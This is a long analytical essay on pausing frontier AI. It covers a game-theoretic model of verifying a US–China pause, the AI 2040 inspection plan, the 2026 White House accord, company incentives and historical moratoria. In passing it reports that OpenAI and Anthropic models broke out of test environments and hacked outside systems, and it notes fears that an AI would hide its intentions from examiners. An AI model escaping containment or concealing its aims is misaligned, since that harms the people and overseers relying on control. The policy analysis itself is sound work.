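Inspectors catch a follower's cheating in time if they find it before the follower catches up with the paused leader. A secret programme that began at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a programme that began later would catch up faster. It would take 8.6 months if it began after one year of pause and 5.7 months if it began after two, even though the gap between the two countries' models would be the same. Inspectors who take up to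 ten months to find a secret programme would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Detecting cheating faster costs more. In the example, the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, but after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than that, so the countries would rather race. The next table shows how this date moves when one assumption changes.

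| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | It cannot start |

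Gan chose the payoffs, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks instead of invented ones, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race looks so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond if the follower cheats, and the follower knows this. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more robust, because it follows from growing compute. If the agreement also froze the number and quality of chips, a secret programme would not get faster by waiting.

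Governments may also want a higher chance of exposing cheating than the game's 32 per cent, at which a country that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take monitoring that costs 5.2 on Gan's scale, more than three times what the agreement is worth. However, a country that overtakes a paused rival may not stay ahead. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts and still completes the takeoff period first.

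### How the United States and China would check each other

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for an agreement of this kind. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group subtitled it *Plan A* because it offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Gan's summary, the countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

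In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how two governments that distrust each other could make the plan work. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers and would send inspectors to the factories. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for huge data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of them. The chips they found would go to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could enter.

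In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 describes a plan in which all training would stop at first. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would probably check that data centres were running only inference. When training resumed, both countries would raise a shared limit on capability at the same time.

Inspectors need a way to check a data centre's work without learning its secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that uses devices to record traffic on the data centre's network. The operator commits in advance to a record of its work, and inspectors draw random samples from it and test them on computers with no outside connection. Sampling keeps the burden low. If 1 per cent of jobs broke the rules, checking 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

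Alexander thinks this technology would take one or two years to get ready. A country that paused first and developed it afterwards could use up a one-year lead before it could check anyone. The equipment therefore has to exist before the pause begins, and some members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to automate software engineering as early as 2027. Official plans are much more modest. In October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a joint warning system for AI incidents to China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. Such a system could get officials used to working together, but it would not show either country what the other was training.

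### What would deter cheating

Under the plan, companies would have to publish their AI research. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan's promise to "let each other see all the AI research". A company or country would then gain little from a discovery, because its rivals would have it too.

If that failed, each side could destroy the other's data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction and proposes it because a collapse of the agreement would leave an overhang. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the aim is to disable the chips before anyone can use them to gain a decisive advantage.

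The 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors miss would still be a danger. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding that many would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's equations imply that a hidden project would take about 15 years to cross the takeoff period, if the country's chips formed one laboratory and the hidden 1.5 per cent did nothing but capability research. That assumes the hidden stock never grows. If it doubled every six months, the time would fall to three and a half years, so inspecting chip factories matters more than searching for old chips. The hidden project would also gain new methods from published research.

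Partly for this reason, the planners want to achieve what they need within a decade or two. Alexander adds that arms control treaties often collapse, and that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary university hardware. The plan therefore allows rapid progress until AI matches top human experts, then uses that AI to work on alignment, medicine and other problems. In the scenario, cancer cures arrive by 2035. Alexander admits that this part is a "pleasant fantasy", but it shows that a long delay to superintelligence need not mean going without better AI.

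### Objections to the plan

The scenario places Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores their governments. He also doubts that leaving data centres exposed to attack would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence is stable partly because a country can still strike back after an attack, but a country about to lose its data centres would have a reason to act first. A false alarm could therefore lead to an attack that destroys them. His objection applies mainly to this form of deterrence. He accepts that large data centres and chip factories are relatively easy to observe.

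The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds no procedure in the scenario for settling disputes short of destroying compute. In one example, a Chinese company in 2031 makes progress towards AI that learns on the job from little data, and people argue about whether to allow it. Real governments would have many disagreements of this kind, and a threat to destroy data centres is too drastic to settle most of them. Negotiators could add a court or a joint commission, but they would have to agree on its powers before the first serious dispute.

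Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether AI research should stay open. One feared that researchers would discover and publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make controlling data centres useless. He wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as they do with nuclear weapons. Another reader replied that if only the two governments knew of such a method, both could secretly use it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to tougher rules if there were enough political will.

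A third reader would control computing power more tightly and worry less about algorithms. He thinks this approach could provide 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would deal better with Gan's deadline, because a secret programme gains less from waiting when few new chips arrive, but it would also leave less compute for using existing models.

### Whether enforcement needs a surveillance state

Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, thinks any ban on training would restrict freedom too much. At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause. Hodak, who was on the same panel, replied that enforcing one would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*.

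The amount of surveillance needed to enforce a pause depends on how much hardware it takes to train a dangerous model. The training runs that Hendrycks wants to stop take place in enormous data centres, using chips from a handful of factories. Governments can inspect those buildings without watching what ordinary people do on their computers, much as they can inspect nuclear plants without searching homes. Hodak's warning applies more to a ban on all AI training, or to a rule on what researchers may tell each other, than to Hendrycks's proposal.

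His objection becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts. Alexander concedes that completely stopping the progress that makes training cheaper could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and Bostrom warns that a strong system of control could push the world toward totalitarianism. If people could one day train a dangerous model on a few ordinary machines, governments would have to monitor far more machines or stop enforcing the pause.

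## Why governments and companies find it hard to stop

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that their industry should slow down. By late November their companies had released several models better than any on sale in the summer, and the White House had responded to the appeal with a voluntary accord. The executives' concern was evidently not enough to slow AI down, and the events of that autumn show what the other obstacles were.

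### How the companies came to endorse a slower pace

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. In August OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said early in September that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

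Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan.

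Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days later, on Saturday 12 September. Altman agreed the same day and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support.

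Altman and Amodei had agreed to less than a pause. Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, though slower than it could be, because safety cases and monitoring have "significant costs". He thought these measures were well worth it. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety, while Altman said OpenAI need not wait for a waiver or a new law.

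### President Trump's answer

When reporters asked Donald Trump about the appeal the next day, he replied that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He acknowledged that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and that he wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports both men's remarks.

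On 14 September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called the warnings "a hoax". He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he invited the companies to the White House.

Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The term is the administration's new name for all AI, and has nothing to do with superintelligence as AI researchers use the word. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the accord asks of any company training or deploying frontier models:

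- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team confirms that the controls work and that staff fix the faults they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

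The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord does not limit how fast a company may improve its models or how much compute it may use. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company may keep training while it works on a repair. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

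The signatories interpreted the accord differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

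The administration has since added deadlines to the accord. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the six companies have until 31 December to form their safety teams and hire auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make the accord more than symbolic, but it is still an agreement about checking models and does not directly slow development.

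### The money comes before the harm

A company can sell a better model as soon as it is ready, while any serious harm the model does usually comes later and mostly affects other people. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech at the launch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

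Sacks thinks companies already have a financial reason to be careful, because a highly damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to enormous legal claims. This argument holds for moderate accidents but not for the largest ones, because owners cannot lose more than the company is worth.

Suppose a company worth 1.75 trillion dollars is considering a model that would add 50 billion to its value but carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing the world 50 trillion. The expected damage is 500 billion dollars. The owners' expected loss is at most 1 per cent of 1.75 trillion, or 17.5 billion, so the model is a good investment for them even if a court would make the company pay everything it had. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm but thinks liability is insufficient without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that the incentives are misaligned.

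Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, raising about 81 billion dollars. The company was worth roughly 1.75 trillion dollars at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but investors bought the shares anyway. At that price, they are counting on years of rapid growth, and the company now has to answer to them.

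Altman instead postponed OpenAI's public offering until at least 2027 so that the company could make safety decisions with confidence. But at the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Staying private may spare a company the daily pressure of a stock price, but its investors still expect a return.

It is less clear how severely investors would punish a slowdown. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that it had postponed training its next model. Its shares had fallen below the offer price within a week of the offering, but by 4 December they stood about 45 per cent above it, as two articles in Fortune reported that month. Share prices move for many reasons, and six weeks is a short delay. Still, the episode does not support the idea that shareholders will not tolerate any delay.

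### No company gains by stopping alone

Sacks told the worried executives to go ahead and slow down, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was right that no law prevented them. Amodei's difficulty is that a company that slows down alone gives up its position without slowing the others, as in Gan's game between two governments. Speaker Johnson wanted the companies to lead, so politicians and companies were each waiting for the other to act.

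Anthropic's policy shows how this reasoning can weaken a commitment to pause. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles increasingly dangerous models. In it, the company committed to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. In a later version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. Futurism, which quotes the passage, links the change to the lack of any law holding Anthropic's competitors to the same rules.

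Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a much weaker promise than the one from 2023, which applied if the company's own precautions had fallen behind, something an auditor could check. The new promise depends on Anthropic's leaders concluding that their whole enterprise is a mistake.

The argument against stopping alone has some merit, because no company has more than a few months' lead and a longer pause would let its rivals overtake it. But the argument sets no upper limit on risk. A developer can use it to justify building any model, provided that someone else would build a more dangerous one, and several developers can believe this about each other. A company that took the argument seriously could promise to stop whenever its main rivals did. It would lose little if they refused, and its response to the idea would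 show whether it objected to stopping at all or only to stopping before its rivals.

Voluntary policies may still help indirectly. If most companies already follow a practice, legislators can require it without much resistance, and they can see from experience whether it works. Amodei believes such policies also have a stronger effect, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take an interest in it. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates name the practice mainly to show that they would fit in. A company also gives up much less by publishing a risk report to attract good engineers than by surrendering a lead, so the method may spread good habits without producing a pause.

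### The dead who can be pictured

Supporters of faster AI development can point to people whom medical advances saved or came too late to save. In his September essay, Amodei mentions his father's death and an early cancer that he himself survived, which doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Anyone who has lost a relative can imagine how an earlier treatment might have helped.

Nobody can do the same for the people a pause would save. If a pause prevented a catastrophe, those people would never know it, and critics would say the danger had been imaginary. Amodei worries that people find the attack on Hugging Face easy to dismiss because it hurt no one.

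The people who might die because of a delay can't be identified in advance, and neither can the people it might save. Nobody can name a patient who will die because Anthropic delayed a training run by two months. Deaths from delay are easier to imagine because disease has already killed millions of people we can remember, while AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, says that people do not tolerate crashes of commercial airliners but do tolerate significant failures of AI. Air travel became safe partly because its failures were visible. A government that waits for the same kind of evidence about AI may get it from an accident much larger than a plane crash.

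Coxon's resignation suggests that warnings can become vivid too, if they come from someone who gives up a job to make them. It moved public debate within days, but it is unclear whether the effect will last without a new event.

### The fear of losing to China

Trump and Johnson worry most about coming second. "Whoever wins AI, wins" implies that there is a finish line and that the first to cross it takes everything. On that view, even a month's delay is reckless. If the advantage instead depends on the size of the lead, a country that is months ahead can accept some delay and still keep part of its advantage.

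Amodei takes the second view. He writes that slowing down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He compares this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. The comparison is imperfect because a better AI model, unlike an extra missile, helps to build the next one, so a small lead in AI could grow.

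Fear of China also affects officials through their concern about blame, which has little to do with whether the fear is justified. A president who slowed American companies and then saw a Chinese model take the lead would bear the blame alone. If an American model caused a disaster, he could share the blame with the company that built it. This gives politicians a reason to let companies decide whether to slow down, as the accord does.

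The administration fears China but has not ruled out all cooperation with it. In his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which it announced during a state visit in September. Officials can also stop a model when they want to. In June, fear of cyberattacks led them to force Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for a couple of weeks. They had to use export controls because the country has no AI-specific safety law. The case shows that even this administration will interrupt a company's business if the danger seems close and specific enough, but a general slowdown would require it to act on dangers that are more distant and less specific.

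### Who would write the rules

Companies that ask for regulation make people suspicious, as the criticism of Amodei's plan in September showed. Sacks said that the plan smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, here by shutting out newer rivals. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought it would end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected that an antitrust waiver would let a handful of laboratories in one country agree among themselves how fast the technology should advance.

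Critics of the industry as a whole also distrusted the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when he wrote. It had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that analysts and former government evaluators also thought the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

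Trump was suspicious for a different reason. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and concluded that the warnings must be false. This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge that the proposal would protect the leading companies from competitors, since a rule that ruined those companies would not protect them.

A freeze on capabilities would benefit whoever was ahead when it began, as would an agreement that included only the leaders. Tighter export controls on chips, which Anthropic supports, would hurt its Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm. But Amodei's principles would exempt small rivals, and he also supports stricter state laws and continued liability, both of which a company trying to capture its regulator would normally oppose.

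The charge of capture is a fair objection to the antitrust waiver, but it is weak against most of the rest. Public officials could address Gomez's complaint by setting any common limit themselves, with smaller companies and other countries represented. This would slow agreement, which is a real drawback for anyone who thinks the danger is 6 to 12 months away.

The same mistrust applies to the evaluators. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, said that outside auditing will remain voluntary and under company control until companies make their commitments firm and public. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board.

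### Words and releases since September

Model releases have not slowed so far. Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis titled its report *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both released new leading models between those dates.

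Capabilities follow the same pattern. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) found that this gain beat the earlier trend. Five points would have taken about four months at the old rate, but the two models were probably not much more than three months apart, since OpenAI was still developing Astra in August. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the new record.

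Two models are too few to establish that progress has sped up. They also came too soon to show whether the companies changed course in September, because developers do much of the work on a model months before they release it. A slowdown that began in September would show up in public scores only in 2027. The index leaves out the models that companies keep for themselves, which matter most if AI is speeding up its own development.

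The steps companies have announced are therefore better evidence for now. The table lists the main ones, with Lifland's estimates of how much each would slow the development of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Company | Step | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators with access like that of employees | None directly |
| Anthropic | A 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones | A delay of about four weeks |
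| Anthropic | Training of the next model postponed by at least six weeks | A delay of two or three days |
| OpenAI | Slower development of Astra, announced in August | Unknown; the model was out by the autumn |
| OpenAI | A promise to give outside evaluators the same access | None directly |
| OpenAI | Public offering put off until at least 2027 | None directly, though it may ease pressure from investors |

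Amodei calls the six-week postponement "very substantial in a race" whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the postponement, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. If the gap between companies is three months, six weeks is half of it, so the sacrifice may be large for Anthropic. But the effect on the world is small when one company acts alone, since research continues in the meantime and rivals do not wait.

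Anthropic has done more than it was obliged to, but its actions could delay advanced AI by weeks, far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. OpenAI's clearest act of restraint came before the September appeal, and it released a better version of the same model within about three months. Progress has still seemed fast, but Altman and Amodei said from the start that it would, so this doesn't prove bad faith.

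### A worried public and no law

In October 2026 the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a poll of American adults titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. People who think so might want training runs stopped, but they might also want protection for workers, fewer data centres, better rules for schools, or no particular remedy. A question that offered a pause and mentioned its drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a smaller lead over China, would measure support for a pause much better, and would probably show less support.

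Opinion of this kind faces several obstacles to becoming law. Voters have to care enough about the subject to choose a candidate by it. In September, with the midterm elections less than seven weeks away, Garekar found lawmakers under growing pressure as public opinion of AI and data centres worsened, but no firm plans among the leaders of Congress. Proposals ranged from limits on biological and nuclear risks to a ban on superintelligence, and a majority can easily favour doing something without a majority favouring any one of these. Since the President opposes a slowdown, supporters would probably also need two thirds of both houses to override his veto.

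AI safety advocates had also asked for little until recently. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that many of them, including Anthropic, had focused on transparency laws, export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. They knew these were insufficient but thought nothing more was possible. As a result, legislators who became alarmed in September had few carefully drafted bills to turn to. Amodei did not outline one until 30 November.

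States have moved faster than Congress to regulate AI, and part of the debate in Washington is whether to stop them. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed an attempt to bar states from regulating AI without a federal law to replace their rules. A state can require disclosure and testing from companies that do business there, but it would struggle to impose a pause on its own because a company could train its models elsewhere.

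The elections have changed the balance of power in Congress, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing. A new majority could hold hearings and pass bills on testing or disclosure. A pause would still need the President's signature or a veto-proof majority, which neither party is likely to have.

### Doubts that do not come from interest

Some of the resistance to a pause has causes other than money and ambition. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, has no shares to protect and suggests several ways to restrain AI companies, including limits on the electricity and water their data centres use. But she considers a coordinated slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Amodei also opposes a pause, even though he considers the technology more dangerous than most politicians do.

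There are good reasons for such doubts, including that we don't know how productive safety research is and that a pause might bind only the careful companies. Johnson's warning against an emergency session of Congress is also reasonable, because legislators in a hurry could write a law that stopped medical models but not the dangerous ones. Some opponents fear that a temporary pause would become permanent.

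Huang sells chips that a pause would make less valuable. This is a reason to check his argument that safety and innovation are compatible, but it doesn't refute it. The same is true of Amodei, who would gain from some of the rules he proposes but may be right about the danger.

One way to tell honest doubt from self-interest is to ask what a person would accept as evidence. Sacks admitted to the executives that "I don't see what you see in the lab". An official who was honestly unsure would want to see it, and could support evaluators who report to the government as well as to the company, tests of unreleased models, and disclosure of how much AI is speeding up research. Because none of these measures requires anyone to believe in catastrophe or stop a training run, a government that refused them as well as a pause would be harder to defend than one that refused only a pause.

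## Whether a temporary pause would end

Some people would accept a short pause but oppose pausing because they doubt it would stay short. If governments kept extending it, the cures and discoveries that people had agreed to delay might never arrive. This objection applies even if the pause makes AI safer, because people would benefit from a safe superintelligence only if someone eventually built it.

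Matthew Barnett developed the objection in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He saw a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. By advanced AI he meant AI that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. His range covers open bans, short pauses that overrun, and restrictions that end after a few decades, so it is not an estimate of how often a temporary pause becomes permanent.

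Some supporters of a pause want a very long one. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a global pause that would ideally last decades. During that time, people would work on alignment or on enhancing human intelligence, or would "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. One of Barnett's critics wanted a moratorium to lead to permanent restrictions on any AI not rigorously shown to be safe.

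### Reasons to keep postponing the restart

People tend to give the present much more weight than the future. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Suppose restarting AI development would cause 6 units of alarm and disruption immediately and bring 10 units of benefit later, and officials count anything in the future at half its value. A year ahead, the restart looks worth 2 units, so they schedule it. On the day, the disruption counts in full and the restart looks worth minus 1, so they put it off for a year, and the following year they do the same.

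The restart can also be postponed repeatedly even if everyone's preferences are consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, and always gain by waiting another 20 years. After 20 years, they are old and want the restart, but younger people with their own reasons for delay have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about cases where a single developer dominates or an international body has wide discretion over timing.

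Institutions can also prolong a pause. Barnett's example is American nuclear power, which has stayed legal but whose capacity has hardly grown since 1990. He blames this partly on regulators who could keep tightening the rules without an obvious limit. An AI regulator might do the same if the law required companies to prove their models safe. Barnett doubts that anyone could meet this standard within decades, because the main fear is that an AI would hide its intentions even under close examination. Other groups might want to keep the pause for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as protecting jobs.

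Barnett adds that restarting becomes more frightening the longer a pause lasts, because the overhang grows. People who foresee a sudden jump in capabilities may respond by extending the limits. Lifting the limits gradually would give opponents more chances to stop the restart.

Bostrom expects a pause to last longer if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatizes the very idea of superintelligence. Barnett fears that attitudes formed under a strict regime could outlive it. He points out that East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do, decades after reunification. In his most extreme scenario, people living under a stable world government come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable, though he does not consider this particularly likely.

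### Whether investors would come back

AI progress might also not recover after a pause legally ends. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (30 November 2026), wolajacy argued that AI progress has only two fundamental drivers, steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment, and that investment depends on momentum and market sentiment. In wolajacy's view, investors are easily scared off and lost momentum is hard to rebuild, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding that would leave only better chips to drive progress.

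At the growth rates given earlier, developers' training compute grows sixteenfold in two years. Better chips alone would take ten years to produce the same increase, so training compute would grow five times more slowly if investment stopped growing.

But better algorithms also drive progress. Barnett cites an estimate that, in computer vision, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months. If general models improved at that rate, a sixteenfold gain from compute and algorithms together would take about 14 months with growing investment and 28 with flat investment. A three-quarters cut in spending would add another 14 months. These figures are rough, because the estimate for algorithms is very uncertain and researchers need compute to test new ideas. Still, they suggest that a severe winter would delay AI by years rather than permanently. Funding for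 AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times.

The size of the collapse also depends on the kind of pause. If companies kept selling existing models, they would keep their revenue, and a cap that moved compute to customers might increase it. Investors who had bet on much better models would still lose money. But a slump may come even without a pause, in which case a pause should not be blamed for it. On the same day as wolajacy's essay, the investor David Cahn wrote in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026) that the AI market was "nosediving" because spending on infrastructure had become unsustainable, even though capabilities were rising fast.

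### Grace's case for stopping too much

Three weeks before wolajacy's essay, Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, dismissed the fear that AI development would never restart after a pause. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares people with this fear to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out, in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as they say, she argues, people will not forget about it. She also asks why anyone would trust the present generation so much more than later ones that they would accept a huge sacrifice to let it make the decision.

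People can remember a technology and still keep it banned, as they have with human cloning. So the value of AI does not guarantee a restart, because someone who wants one must also have the power to bring it about. Grace's point about later generations is stronger. If people in 2050 know more about AI than we do and still choose to wait, they may be right. However, the people who died during the wait will have had no say in that choice, and a badly designed treaty could prevent a restart even if a later majority wanted one.

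Grace also thinks the stakes of regulating too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little. Whether this is true depends on whose interests count. On Bostrom's figures, people now alive would live 1,400 more years with superintelligence and 40 without it, so a permanent pause would be almost as great a loss to them as extinction. wolajacy similarly considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of catastrophe.

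On the same figures, a pause that cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it never ending was below about 11 per cent. If it cut the risk from 50 to 25 per cent, the limit would be about 35 per cent. Both limits leave aside deaths during the wait. So on a person-affecting view, the permanence objection is serious but not decisive. If later generations count as well, Grace is much closer to the truth, because they could end a pause that had gone on too long but could not undo extinction.

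### What happened to earlier pauses

Governments and scientists have halted other technologies, with very different results.

| Pause | Scope | Who could lift it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms | The scientists observing it | They agreed to resume under strict guidelines |
| Risky virus research in the United States, 2014–17 | New federal funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The federal government | It lifted the pause and introduced a special review of such projects |
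| Human reproductive cloning, from the late 1990s | Creating a cloned baby | Each country's legislature | The bans remain, with no end in sight |
| German nuclear power, from March 2011 | The oldest reactors, for three months | The government, then parliament | Parliament voted to close every reactor, and the last three shut in April 2023 |
| Swiss nuclear power, 1990–2000 | New nuclear plants, for ten years | Voters, or the expiry date | The ban expired, but no company built a plant |

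The DNA moratorium was voluntary and narrow. In April 1974, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, a group of scientists asked their colleagues to suspend the experiments that seemed most dangerous, which were those with animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide whether to resume. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that they chose to go ahead under strict guidelines, though not unanimously. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued the guidelines in July 1976.

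The scientists at Asilomar had little data on how dangerous the experiments were, but they ended the moratorium because they thought they could contain the remaining danger. This shows that a pause can end without the proof of safety that Barnett considers unattainable. The technique had also attracted commercial interest by then. Stanford University had applied for a patent on it in November 1974, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976.

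The American pause on virus research lasted longer. The government announced it on 17 October 2014, and NIH ended it on 19 December 2017 with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), when a new framework for reviewing such projects was ready. "Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the agency had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The debate continued after 2017, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

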